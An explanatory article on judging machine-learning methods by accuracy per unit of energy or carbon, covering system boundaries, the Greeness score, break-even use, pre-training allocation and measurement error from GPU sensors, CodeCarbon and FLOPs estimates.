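# Accuracy per kilowatt-hour and per unit of carbon: measures for comparing machine-learning methods

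## Why judge a method by accuracy per unit of energy or carbon?

Accuracy per unit of energy compares machine-learning methods by both how often they are right and how much electricity they use. A machine-learning method fits a model to example data so that the model can sort, translate or predict things that were not in the examples. Researchers usually rank methods by accuracy alone, the share of test cases the model gets right. Since about 2019, some have proposed weighing accuracy against the electricity a method uses, or against the greenhouse gases emitted in generating that electricity.

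Judging methods by accuracy per unit of energy or carbon can change which one ranks first. For example, two hypothetical image classifiers, programs that name the object in a photograph, might each process the same million photographs. Classifier A names 87% of them correctly and uses 3 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity, while classifier B names 85% correctly and uses 0.3 kWh. A is more accurate by two percentage points, but the plain ratio of accuracy to energy is 29 points per kWh for A and 283 for B, so B ranks first on that measure by almost ten to one.

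Real classifiers differ by far more than this. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2024), in *Double-Exponential Increases in Inference Energy*, measured 1,200 models on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and found that energy per image varied by a factor of about 10,000. The first tenfold rise in energy raised accuracy from about 40% to 80%. The second added about 7 points, the third added 3, and the fourth added almost nothing.

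### Units

Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, measured in watts. One watt is one joule per second. Energy is power multiplied by time, measured in joules or kilowatt-hours (kWh), and one kWh is 3.6 million joules. An accelerator is the chip, usually a graphics processor (GPU), that does most of a model's arithmetic. If Classifier A runs on an accelerator that draws 300 watts for ten hours, or 36,000 seconds, the chip uses 10.8 million joules, or 3 kWh.

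A method's emissions are the energy it uses multiplied by the carbon intensity of the electricity, which is the grams of carbon dioxide equivalent emitted per kWh at a given place and time. ("Equivalent" means that other greenhouse gases are counted as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.) *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* (2026) uses 2024 averages of 36 grams per kWh for Sweden and 143 for Denmark. Classifier A's 3 kWh therefore come to 108 grams in Sweden and 429 in Denmark, so a carbon figure depends on the grid as well as the method.

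Power alone is a poor basis for comparison because a machine can meet a power limit by working slowly, as *Exploring the Design Space of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks at Large Scale* (2016) points out. A processor that draws 200 watts while handling four video frames a second uses 50 joules per frame. At a lower frame rate, it draws less power but may use just as much energy per frame. A system that handles 15 frames a second on 30 watts does save energy, using only 2 joules per frame.

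A model uses energy during training, when it is fitted to data, and during inference, each time the trained model is used. When nobody has measured this energy, researchers often instead use FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations a computation needs, which they can calculate from the model's design.

### Where the proposal came from

Engineers have long rated computers by performance per watt. In 2015 the Low-Power Image Recognition Challenge brought the idea to machine learning, with phones, drones and other battery-powered devices in mind. Teams connected their own hardware to a power meter and had ten minutes to find the objects in thousands of images. The score was accuracy divided by watt-hours. Alyamkin, Ardi and colleagues (2019), in *Low-Power Computer Vision*, report that the winning score rose about 24-fold by 2018, although that year's top scorer was about half as accurate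 as one of the runners-up.

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, focused on the energy used in training and the resulting carbon emissions. They ran several language models for up to a day each, sampled the power draw of the chips, and multiplied it by the full training times that the models' developers had reported. For example, the hardware used to train the larger version of the original Transformer, the design on which today's language models are based, drew 1,515 watts for 84 hours, or 127 kWh. Multiplying by 1.58 to account for cooling and other data-centre overheads gives 201 kWh. At the US average of 0.954 pounds of carbon dioxide per kWh, the training run emitted 192 pounds, or 87 kilograms.

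The same paper's figure for neural architecture search became famous. The search, in which a program tries many candidate designs to find a good one, emitted 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes), about five times what a car emits in its lifetime, including fuel. Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025) trace in *Misinformation by Omission* how the press turned this into a figure for training any AI model, although the smallest training run in the original paper emitted 26 pounds. In 2025 they collected 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy use, and nine still repeated the claim about five cars.

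A month after Strubell's paper, Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, asked the field to judge research by efficiency as well as accuracy. They had sampled 60 papers from three leading conferences and found that 90% of those from one, 80% from another and 75% from the third aimed to improve accuracy. They wanted a measure that would be stable across laboratories, dates and machines. Carbon emissions depend on the local grid and electricity use depends on the hardware, so they proposed that papers report FLOPs. A 2025 review, also titled *Green AI*, found that the literature still bases its use of the term "Green AI" on their definition.

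Henderson, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards the Systematic Reporting of the Energy and Carbon Footprints*, thought FLOPs a poor substitute for measuring energy directly. Across image classifiers of different designs, they found a correlation of 0.29 between FLOPs and measured energy, though within a single family of designs the correlation was almost perfect. The question is still open, because Yang and colleagues later found a correlation of 0.87 across a much larger set. They objected that Henderson's group had fed every model one image at a time, which leaves a modern GPU mostly idle.

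Henderson's group also released software that logs a program's power draw, and asked that every paper state its energy use and emissions. Strubell and Schwartz had wanted resource use reported next to accuracy. Henderson's group went further and publicly ranked reinforcement-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error, by average reward per kWh. They calculated that if 235 students each trained an algorithm five times on the video game Pong, choosing one common algorithm over another would save 888 kWh, or about 0.76 kWh per run, for similar results. *Greener Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still compares algorithms on Atari games by dividing reward by energy.

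### Reporting in 2025 and 2026

Few researchers took up the request. In a random sample of 100 papers from the 2019 NeurIPS conference, one of the field's largest, Henderson and colleagues found one that measured energy and none that gave a carbon figure. McGinness, Pagendam and Offner (2026), in *Beyond State-of-the-Art*, used a language model to read all 5,285 papers in the main track of NeurIPS 2025. About 1% mentioned sustainability or environmental impact, whether or not they measured it.

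About 40% of those papers did report some measure of the computation they used, but such reports often lack the detail needed to calculate kWh. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) manually checked 240 language-processing papers that reported using GPUs and found that only 92 (38%) gave any indication of how much computing the work used.

Published models are no better documented. Hugging Face, the main public library of models, holds more than two million repositories, and *Hugging Carbon* (2026) counted 2,422 with an entry for emissions. Luccioni and colleagues examined 754 notable models released since 2010. The share whose developers directly reported energy use or emissions peaked at 10% in 2022, then fell as companies began to treat such details as commercial secrets. By early 2025, most new notable models came with too little information for outsiders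 to estimate either figure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also found that companies disclosed very little about the environmental impact of building their models.

There has been pressure to report energy use and emissions. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, asked that papers state their emissions so that researchers would compete on more than quality. Dos Santos Ferreira, Lawrence and Paleyes (2026), in *Optimising for Energy Efficiency and Performance in Machine Learning*, read Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act as obliging model providers to publish their energy use. For now, anyone who wants to calculate accuracy per kWh will usually have to measure the energy use themselves.

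### Four reasons, and the measure each one needs

The reason most people think of first is climate. Meta reported 11,390 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for its Llama 3 family of language models, and Luccioni and colleagues put that at more than 40 times the five-cars figure. Climate impact depends on total emissions, which vary with the grid and with how often people use the model. A ratio doesn't measure that total, so an efficient model with a billion users can easily emit more than an inefficient one that nobody uses.

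Someone worried about money needs a different measure, because electricity is a small part of the bill. Strubell and colleagues used 4,789 training jobs and about 240,000 GPU-hours to develop one of their own language models. The electricity would have cost $9,870, which is between 3% and 10% of the $103,000 to $350,000 it would have cost to rent the same computing in the cloud. For a company with a model in service, most of the spending may come after training. Dos Santos Ferreira and colleagues cite a statement by Amazon's cloud business that inference can account for up to 90% of the cost of machine-learning computation.

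On a drone or a phone, the relevant measure is joules per inference on that device, subject to a power limit because a small device can shed only so much heat. The carbon intensity of the grid hardly matters here, and neither does training, which took place in a data centre. Dividing accuracy by energy also has its plainest meaning here, as the number of correct answers per battery charge.

Another reason is fairness between research groups. Gowda, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Watt for What*, argue that scoring accuracy per unit of electricity would let universities and startups compete with the largest companies, and Schwartz and colleagues wanted an undergraduate with a laptop to be able to write a first-rate paper. The obstacle for such groups is access to hardware. Strubell and colleagues estimated that buying enough hardware for their own project would have cost $145,000. Accuracy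 per gram of carbon would do little for these groups, since a company running ten thousand chips on hydroelectric power would score well and be no easier to match. Counting FLOPs comes closer to measuring the hardware a method needs, but Schwartz and colleagues concede that it ignores memory, and some models are too big to fit on a single GPU.

### The case for accuracy alone

A mistake can cost more than the electricity used to run the model. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, compared language models on hard mathematics problems by putting a dollar price on running the model, on each second of waiting, and on each error. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and so cost more to run, came out ahead once an error cost more than one cent. If the user valued waiting time at $10 a minute, the threshold for an error rose to $10.

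Many errors cost more than that. Zellinger and Thomson estimate the cost of a medical diagnostic error at $333 by multiplying an average malpractice payout of about $500,000 by the chance that such an error leads to a lawsuit. This figure leaves out the harm to the patient, so it is surely too low. They advise using the most powerful model available for most serious work.

The same calculation supports choosing Classifier A. It makes 20,000 fewer mistakes than B on a million photographs and uses 2.7 kWh more. At 12 cents per kWh, the US average that Strubell's group used, the extra electricity costs 32 cents, so A is the better choice if avoiding a mistake is worth more than two thousandths of a cent. Even if rented hardware adds 35 times the cost of the electricity, the top of Strubell's range, the threshold is still below a tenth of a cent.

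This counts only the user's own bill, but adding the harm that emissions do to other people changes the sum very little. Henderson and colleagues priced the 8 kilograms emitted by their experiments at 38 cents, using an estimate of climate damage specific to the United States. At that rate, A's extra emissions on the Danish grid cost about two cents. Damage to the whole world would be higher, but it would have to be about ten thousand times higher to raise the threshold to one cent per mistake.

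The argument is weaker where nobody can say what an error costs. The architecture search in Strubell's paper raised BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, by 0.1 and used at least $150,000 of computing. Henderson and colleagues left it to economists to say what a gain in BLEU is worth. Much research consists of small gains on benchmarks like this one, with no customer whose losses could be used to price an error. The argument is also weaker for battery-powered devices such as drones, which can't use even an accurate model once the battery is flat.

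There is also a case for allowing some energy-intensive research. Henderson and colleagues supported emissions reporting but wanted it only to raise awareness, because nobody can tell in advance which of these experiments will lead to a method that saves more energy than the experiment used. Schwartz and colleagues likewise called compute-heavy research valuable and objected only to its dominance.

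The architecture search that produced the Evolved Transformer is the best example. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) found that the original estimate of the search's emissions, 284 tonnes, was 88 times too high for an efficient operator such as Google, and put the figure at about 3.2 tonnes. Using the Evolved Transformer then saved 48.5 tonnes in the training of a single later model, roughly 15 times what the search had emitted. Had the original estimate been right, that saving would have offset only a sixth of the search's emissions. Mehlin, Schacht and Lanquillon (2023), in *Towards energy-efficient Deep Learning*, call it debatable whether architecture search counts as an energy-efficient technique. In 2019, the Evolved Transformer would have scored far behind the ordinary Transformer if the whole search were counted, but ahead of it if only the later training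 run were.

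## Which energy should be counted: training, searching or use?

Whether the search behind the Evolved Transformer is counted depends on the system boundary, which specifies the stages and equipment that an energy figure includes. The choice of stages can affect the figure more than the choice of equipment. For the Olmo 3 language models, probably the best-documented recent case, counting the whole data centre instead of the GPUs alone roughly doubles the energy, while counting the whole project instead of the final training runs multiplies it by six.

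### From pre-training to inference

A large language model passes through nearly every stage that a boundary might include. Pre-training fits it to a very large, general body of text. Fine-tuning then trains it on a smaller set of examples, for instance to follow instructions or solve mathematics problems. Before a long run, developers train many trial models to find good settings, and some of the long runs fail. They may compress the finished model so that it needs less energy per answer. Inference, the last stage, continues for as long as anyone uses the model.

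Developers who report energy use at all usually count only the final training run. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) also counts trial runs and failures for Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The table below compares the GPU-hours behind the released models with the total when these are included.

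| Stage | Final runs (GPU-hours) | All runs (GPU-hours) | All ÷ final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 1,284,762 | 4,074,452 | 3.2 |
| Mid-training (more pre-training, on selected text) | 62,183 | 2,481,054 | 39.9 |
| Fine-tuning on worked examples | 21,293 | 299,635 | 14.1 |
| Preference tuning (on pairs of better and worse answers) | 1,947 | 67,269 | 34.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 115,142 | 1,412,630 | 12.3 |
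| Total | 1,485,329 | 8,335,040 | 5.6 |

Development, meaning everything except the final runs, took 82% of the GPU-hours and 81% of the GPU energy. These shares exclude the work of generating artificial training text, which the team did on a separate supercomputer. With that work included, the project used about 12.3 million kWh, about two-thirds of it for development and about a sixth each for the final runs and the text generation.

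Development's share has grown quickly. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) reported 459,000 kWh for developing an earlier set of OLMo models and 913,000 kWh for their final training, so development used a third of the total. (The Olmo 3 paper gives the earlier share as about half, but that is the ratio of development to final training.) The team attributes the rise to Olmo 3 having at least six stages to tune, whereas a model that only goes through pre-training needs one round of experiments.

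Commercial developers also seem to spend most of their research computing budgets on work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. These are shares of money rather than energy, and they rest on rough estimates of how efficiently each company ran its chips.

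Counting only the final run favours whichever method needed the most tuning. Multiplying every final-run figure by five or six would not correct this, because the right multiple varies. In Olmo 3 it was about 3 for pre-training and 35 for preference tuning.

### What a missing stage hides

Distillation trains a small network, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The student uses little energy to run, and it can also appear to use little energy to train if the count leaves out the energy used to train the teacher. Pruning, which removes the least useful parts of a trained network, can be undercounted in the same way because someone must first train the full-size network.

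The teacher model may even belong to another company. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models to train its own. An energy figure for MiniMax's data centres would exclude the electricity used to train Claude. A company behind the leaders can also skip experiments whose results it already knows, which would make its methods look more energy-efficient than they are. Denain and Wu looked for this effect in the spending figures and found it at MiniMax but not at Z.ai, so the evidence is limited.

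Leaving out the energy used for fine-tuning favours specialised models. Sudhi, Billi and colleagues (2026), in *Tug of Watts*, tested 13 language models on medical questions before and after fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters scored 74.2% and used 0.054 kWh on the test, while a 14-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning scored 74.7% and used 0.077 kWh. On the test alone, the smaller model used 30% less energy for nearly the same accuracy, but this omits the energy of fine-tuning, which Sudhi and colleagues say should be spread over the model's working life. If fine-tuning took 1 kWh, for example, the smaller model would have to answer the whole test about 43 times before it saved energy overall.

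Developers now often train small models for far longer than would be efficient if only training computation mattered, because small models need less computation to run afterwards. Measuring only inference energy leaves out the long training that made this saving possible, and measuring only training energy leaves out the saving itself.

### The Greeness measure

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Full-Cycle Energy Consumption Benchmark for Low-Carbon Computer Vision*, proposed a score that includes both. They called it "Greeness":

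**Greeness = accuracy^τ ÷ (uses × energy per use + training energy)**

Training energy here includes all energy used before the first use of the model, including energy for the teacher model in distillation and for the search in neural architecture search. "Uses" means the number of inferences before the developer retrains the model from scratch. The exponent τ (tau) sets how heavily accuracy counts, and the main results use τ = 2.

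The benchmark applied this score to image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs of 100 kinds of object. The networks are all old designs and the energy figures cover only the GPU, but the table is unusually easy to recompute. In the selection below, VGG16 and ResNet20 are standard networks with 16 and 20 layers, and DARTS and ProxylessNAS are methods of architecture search.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Training energy (Wh) | Wh per million uses | Greeness at 500 million uses |
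|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, 8-bit | 73.22 | 138.59 | 0.572 | 12.63 |
| VGG16, pruned | 70.59 | 154.27 | 0.561 | 11.46 |
| ResNet20, distilled | 71.16 | 244.74 | 0.478 | 10.47 |
| ProxylessNAS | 77.61 | 280.78 | 0.648 | 9.96 |
| VGG16, unmodified | 73.37 | 138.59 | 0.893 | 9.20 |
| DARTS | 76.87 | 4,352.13 | 2.339 | 1.07 |

For the 8-bit VGG16, 500 million uses take 286 Wh and training takes 139 Wh, 424 Wh in all after rounding. Dividing 73.22 squared by that total gives 12.63. (The paper defines accuracy as a number between 0 and 1, but its published scores use percentages. With τ = 2 this makes every score 10,000 times larger and leaves the ranking alone.)

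Quantization produces the 8-bit network by storing the network's numbers with fewer digits. It cut the energy per use by 36% and lowered accuracy by 0.15 points. The benchmark records no extra training energy for the conversion, so the 8-bit network uses less total energy than the unmodified VGG16 almost from the first use. Li and colleagues recommend quantization whenever the hardware supports it.

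DARTS has the second-highest accuracy in the table and by far the lowest score. It used 31 times as much training energy as VGG16, and the network it found also uses four times as much energy per image as the 8-bit VGG16. Even if its training had used no energy, DARTS would have scored only 5.05 at 500 million uses, behind the unmodified VGG16. ProxylessNAS also searches for a design, but it reached a higher accuracy than DARTS with a fifteenth of the training energy. The benchmark is therefore evidence against DARTS in this setting, but much weaker evidence against architecture search in general.

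### Break-even use

Any score that combines training energy with energy in use depends on how many inferences are assumed, and the ranking of methods can change with that number. If one method takes more energy to train than another but less per inference, its break-even use is the number of inferences after which it has used less energy in total. This number equals the extra training energy divided by the energy saved per inference.

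The distilled ResNet20 took 244.74 Wh to train, 106.15 Wh more than the 8-bit VGG16. It uses 4.78 × 10⁻⁷ Wh each time it is run, compared with 5.72 × 10⁻⁷ Wh for the VGG16. At a saving of 0.94 × 10⁻⁷ Wh per use, it takes about 1.13 billion uses to make up for the extra training energy. By then each network has used less than 0.8 kWh in total, or about nine cents' worth of electricity at the US price used earlier.

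This result depends on counting the energy used to train the teacher. The benchmark includes that energy in the 244.74 Wh but does not list it separately. If the teacher's training took more than 106.15 Wh, leaving it out would mean the student used less energy overall from the first use, so there would be no break-even point. The teacher's training probably did take more than that, because the teacher had 56 layers to the student's 20 and trained for as many passes through the data.

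The crossing point also depends on accuracy. ResNet20 is about two points less accurate than the 8-bit VGG16, so with τ = 2 it must use about 5.5% less energy in total for the two Greeness scores to be equal. It reaches that level at about 1.8 billion uses. With τ = 10, which Li and colleagues also tried, the scores never become equal.

A method can overtake another on Greeness without ever breaking even on energy. ProxylessNAS uses more energy than the pruned VGG16 both in training and per use, so the gap between their totals widens with use. It still eventually scores higher on Greeness because it is seven points more accurate. Li and colleagues report that this happens after 1.37 billion uses, but the figures in their table give about 3.1 billion, so anyone relying on a published break-even point should probably recalculate it.

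How often a model is retrained matters as much as how often it is used. A company that retrains its classifier from scratch every month would need 1.13 billion uses a month, or about 436 every second, to justify the distilled ResNet20.

### Training and inference in large models

For a language model, it is also useful to know how many requests it takes for inference to use as much energy as training. Morrison and colleagues estimated this number in 2025 by running several models on a single GPU with a fixed set of 2,400 prompts. OLMo 2 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, had taken 157,000 kWh to train. When requests arrived at one per second, each used about 0.15 Wh, so inference would match training after 1.05 billion requests. When all the requests arrived at once, the GPU could process many together, and each used about a twentieth as much energy, so inference would match training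 after 20.9 billion requests.

A service with 100 million requests a day would reach the first of those points in 11 days and the second in about seven months. A research model that a few hundred people download may never reach either, so nearly all of its energy goes to training. The figures count only the final training run. Including the energy used in development, at the average rate for that family of models, would raise both figures by half.

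Longer training raises the number of requests needed to reach that point. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of about the same size as OLMo 2 7B, would need 9.1 billion requests at one per second, almost nine times as many. It used slightly less energy per request, so the two would look about equal if only inference were counted, despite the large difference in training energy.

Across the industry, inference now seems to use more energy than training. A 2026 report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), as quoted in the newsletter article *The IEA Weighs in*, says the balance has "already shifted decisively from training to inference". Individual developers may differ. According to press figures collected by Epoch AI, a research group, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training out of about $9.7 billion in total expenses for 2025. The remaining $5.6 billion covered running its models, salaries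 and everything else. These figures measure spending, and a dollar spent on training may not buy the same amount of electricity as a dollar spent on inference.

The line between training and inference is also less clear than it used to be. Olmo 3 Think is a model that reasons at length before answering. In the 32-billion-parameter version, 87% of the energy used in its own final training stages went on generating practice answers for reinforcement learning. This is the same computation that the model performs for a user, so a data-centre operator who sorted jobs by type of computation would count it as inference, even though its purpose is training.

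Break-even counts also go out of date. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) reports that the energy per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. If the energy per use of two methods falls tenfold, so does the energy saved per use by choosing the more efficient one, and methods already trained need ten times as many uses to break even. The same report finds that reasoning, video generation and AI agent tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query, which reduces the number of uses needed to break even. A published count therefore depends on its assumptions about the hardware and the kind of request.

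### Who pays for pre-training?

Many methods now start from a model that someone else pre-trained. One base model can serve thousands of later projects, so anyone comparing methods has to decide whether to count all, part or none of the pre-training energy for each project.

Gowda and colleagues count all of the energy, including pre-training. For two image models, BEiT and MAE, pre-training used more than 90% of the electricity. They also tested a video classifier from two starting points. The version that started from CLIP, a large model trained on images and captions, was 69.5% accurate, and the other was 67.5% accurate. Including pre-training, the CLIP version used 7,614 kWh and the other used 1,421 kWh, and their proposed composite score ranked the less accurate version higher. For a second set of videos, they counted 7,632 kWh for the CLIP version, which included the same pre-training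 again.

Counting all the training energy against a single task puts any method designed for reuse at a disadvantage. In another of their examples, pre-training improved an image classifier by 6% but used ten times the electricity of training it from scratch. Suppose one-twentieth of the larger total went to fine-tuning, which would have to be repeated for each new task. If 19 tasks shared the pre-training, the average electricity per task would equal that of training from scratch, and with more tasks it would be lower.

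Counting none of the pre-training energy has the opposite fault. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, show that the information gained per joule can grow without limit when the energy used to prepare a resource is left out. In theory, a machine can copy information into computer memory that has already been cleared while giving off almost no heat. Clearing the memory takes energy, and the ratio has a limit again once the accounting boundary includes that step. Producing a pre-trained model takes far more energy than clearing memory, so leaving it out will make a small amount of fine-tuning look extraordinarily efficient.

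Olmo 3 shows how much the choice of which energy to count can matter. Its 32-billion-parameter Think and Instruct models share a base model that took 1,514,671 kWh. The final runs after that took 98,464 kWh for Think and 5,659 kWh for Instruct. The last column below shows the accuracy Think would need to match Instruct on the plain ratio of accuracy to training energy, if Instruct scored 70% on some test.

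| Share of the base charged to each model | Think's energy relative to Instruct's | Accuracy Think would need |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.4 times | impossible |
| Half | 1.12 times | 78.5% |
| All | 1.06 times | 74.3% |

Paradoxically, charging more for pre-training helps the more expensive method, because a large shared cost hides the difference between the two.

The rule should depend on the decision being made. Someone choosing between two models that are already available for download can't save any of the electricity used to train them, so it makes sense to leave that electricity out. A laboratory deciding whether to pre-train a new model should count all the electricity for training, including the trial runs. For published comparisons, it is hard to set a fair fraction of the training electricity to count, because nobody knows in advance how many projects will share a base model. The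 fraction would also shrink each time another project adopted the model, so a method's score would improve without any change to the method.

A marginal ratio, which divides the accuracy gained by the extra energy used, avoids the problem when two methods start from the same base. Think used 92,805 kWh more than Instruct under all three rules, as long as both are assigned the same share of the base's energy, so the ratio doesn't change. This doesn't help with the two video classifiers, which started from different models.

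For such cases, Takahashi and Hayashi recommend reporting the total for the widest practical boundary, broken down into parts such as training and inference. Morrison and colleagues ask developers to list each stage of training separately and to state development energy, if only as a multiple of the final run's energy. With those figures, readers who disagree about how to allocate pre-training energy can calculate the score under their own rules.

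## How far do hardware, software and meters change the result?

Two groups that agree on a system boundary can still publish very different energy figures for the same model, because the figure also depends on the meter, the chip and the software. The meter often matters least: a careful reading from a GPU's own power sensor is within about 5% of the true value, while better software has cut energy use about fourfold for the average image classifier and twelvefold for one language model.

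### Wall meters

A meter between the machine's plug and the socket gives the most complete reading, because it captures the fans, the memory and the losses in the power supply as well as the chips. *MLPerf Power* (Tschand, Rajan and colleagues, 2024) sets out the rules of an industry benchmark that uses certified meters of this kind for most of its inference tests. A test that finishes in under 60 seconds must repeat until a minute has passed, so that a brief fluctuation can't determine the result.

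A wall meter can't separate the jobs running on a shared machine, and a cluster of ten thousand chips is too large to plug into one. For large training runs, the MLPerf rules allow readings from the cluster's own monitoring system and estimates for the network switches. Cooling is harder to treat fairly because an air-cooled server's reading includes its fans, while a liquid-cooled server's reading leaves out the cooling equipment elsewhere in the building. This makes liquid-cooled servers look more efficient than they are.

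### The sensor on the GPU

Most researchers instead read the power sensor built into the GPU. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 Nvidia GPUs and checked those they had physical access to against an external meter. Nvidia says the sensor is accurate to within 5 watts, but they found an error of about 5 per cent, which is 35 watts on a chip drawing 700.

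On Nvidia's A100 and H100 data-centre GPUs, the sensor also misses most of the activity because it averages power over only 25 milliseconds out of every 100. Repeated runs of one program that took a third of a second on an A100 gave readings from 80 to 200 watts.

When Yang and colleagues ran nine ordinary programs once each, the energy figures were off by 39% on average. The error fell to 5% when they repeated each program 32 times or for at least five seconds, added short pauses so that the sensor caught different parts of the work, and discarded the readings from the start-up period.

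The remaining 5% comes from the manufacturing tolerance of a resistor on the card. This error differs between cards of the same model, but on any one card it is nearly the same percentage at every power level. It therefore cancels when two methods run on the same card. If they run on different cards, one sensor might read 5% high and the other 5% low, which would distort the comparison by about 11%.

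### Software trackers

A GPU sensor measures only the GPU, so many researchers use a tracking program that adds estimates for the rest of the machine. The best known is CodeCarbon, a free tool. CodeCarbon's *Methodology* explains in detail how it works. It takes a reading every 15 seconds by default. This long interval causes little error for Nvidia GPUs, because CodeCarbon reads the chip's running total of energy use where it can, rather than its power at that instant.

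For the main processor (CPU), the program uses a similar energy counter if it has permission to read one. Otherwise it falls back on a formula based on the processor's rated power, or thermal design power, which is the heat that its cooling system must be able to remove:

**CPU power = rated power × (0.1 + 0.9 × load³)**

CodeCarbon's formula estimates a processor's power from its load, the fraction of its capacity in use. Sudhi and colleagues used this formula in their medical tests, on a machine with two processors rated at 225 watts each. For that machine, it gives 45 watts when the processors are idle, 96 watts at half load and 450 watts at full load. CodeCarbon also has a setting for shared machines that replaces the curve with a straight line, which gives 225 watts at half load instead of 96. According to the documentation, the numbers in both formulas have no source.

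CodeCarbon's figure for memory is even more of a guess. It infers the number of memory modules from the total capacity and assigns up to 5 watts to each on ordinary servers, so 64 gigabytes count as 20 watts and 128 gigabytes as 38. This power figure stays the same whatever the program does, so the slower of two methods on the same machine is assigned more memory energy. By default, the total leaves out cooling, and CodeCarbon lists fans and power-supply losses among the things the processor's counter misses.

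Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, compared CodeCarbon with a wall meter for 50 image and language models on one workstation and found that CodeCarbon's figures were 20–30% too low. *The Right Information Extraction Pipeline Depends on the Document* (2026) argues that such a consistent shortfall doesn't affect comparisons between methods. This is mostly right, but a comparison would still be off by about 14% if the shortfall were 20% for one method and 30% for the other.

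The argument fails when one method runs on the CPU and the other on the GPU, as the same paper acknowledges. In Fischer's worst case, CodeCarbon missed 5,225 joules per thousand images when a classifier ran on the CPU, but 12 joules when it ran on the GPU. Fischer compares absolute errors, so some of that gap may exist only because the CPU used more energy.

Tracking can also slow down the work. *Towards Sustainable NLP* (Poddar, Koley and colleagues, 2025) found that language models ran in 15–50% less time without the trackers. It also compared CodeCarbon with CarbonTracker, a similar tool that reads the same sensors. The two tools ranked the test batches by energy use in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but the correlation between their energy figures was only 0.61.

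### Estimates from rated power and FLOPs

The easiest estimate without a meter is the chip's rated power multiplied by the running time. Fischer tested this too and found it was off by up to 40% in either direction. The estimate was too high for small models, which don't keep the chip busy, and too low for large ones, so rankings based on it favour large models.

When even the running time is unknown, researchers estimate energy from FLOPs:

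**energy = FLOPs ÷ the chip's peak speed × rated power**

Going by its ratings, a chip that draws 250 watts and performs 100 trillion operations a second uses 2.5 joules per trillion operations, so a classifier that needs 20 billion operations per image would use 0.05 joules per image. *Energy Considerations of Large Language Model Inference and Efficiency Optimizations* (2025) treats this calculation as an ideal that no real system is expected to reach. When Yang and colleagues measured ImageNet classifiers, the energy used was about 3.1 times the estimate on average and nearly 40 times in the worst cases. At the average ratio, the example classifier would probably use about 0.16 joules per image.

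The estimates are wrong mainly because they assume that chips run at peak speed, which chips rarely reach because they spend much of their time waiting for data. The error varies enough from model to model to change the ranking, which would stay the same if every estimate were three times too low.

FLOPs are still a fair guide when models differ greatly in size, as the strong correlation across the ImageNet classifiers shows. Activations (the intermediate values that a network calculates) had a slightly stronger correlation, at 0.90, and the number of parameters had a weaker one, at 0.66. The evidence for using FLOPs to choose between similar models is weaker. Getzner, Charpentier and Günnemann (2023), in *Accuracy Is Not the Only Metric That Matters*, predicted CPU energy mostly from operation counts. Their predictions explained over 97% of the variation in energy for randomly generated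 single layers, but only 35% for complete real networks. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) found no correlation between FLOPs and energy on one programming task and a positive one on another.

The table below shows how far each method could distort a comparison. The last column combines the known errors in the least favourable way, except in the bottom row, which compares the worst case with an average model.

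| How the energy figure was obtained | Known error | Possible distortion between two methods |
|---|---|---|
| GPU sensor, same card, repeated runs | about 5% | under 1% |
| GPU sensor, different cards | about 5% each | 11% |
| CodeCarbon, same machine, both on the GPU | 20–30% too low | 14% |
| Rated power × time | 40% too low to 40% too high | 2.3 times |
| FLOPs and rated power | 3 times too low on average, 40 at worst | 13 times |

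### 1,200 classifiers, two GPUs, two sets of software

The ImageNet study by Yang and colleagues is the largest test of how hardware and software affect a ranking. They ran 1,200 trained classifiers from a public library on the same A100 card and the same H100 card. On each card they used both PyTorch, the standard research tool, and TensorRT, Nvidia's program for making trained models run faster. Each measurement followed a warm-up run and lasted more than 10 seconds and 13 repetitions.

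They also varied the batch size, the number of inputs a model processes together, doubling it from one until the GPU's memory was full. Testing every model on one image at a time, as Henderson's group had done, makes large models look better than they should, because small ones leave more of the GPU idle. They therefore compared the models using each one's most efficient batch size.

Switching from PyTorch to TensorRT cut the energy per image by a factor of 3.9 on the A100 and 4.0 on the H100. The published spread suggests that the factor was between 2.5 and 6 for about two-thirds of the models. A classifier measured in PyTorch can easily rank below a worse one measured in TensorRT.

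Even when all the models switch to a new set-up together, their order of energy use changes. A rank correlation (ρ) of 1 would mean that the order was identical in both set-ups. The last column gives the typical (root-mean-square) shift in rank, √((1 − ρ)(n² − 1) ÷ 6), for n = 1,200 models.

| Change | Rank correlation | Typical shift in rank |
|---|---|---|
| A100 to H100, both with TensorRT | 0.9943 | 37 places |
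| PyTorch to TensorRT on the A100 | 0.9345 | 125 places |
| PyTorch to TensorRT on the H100 | 0.9201 | 138 places |

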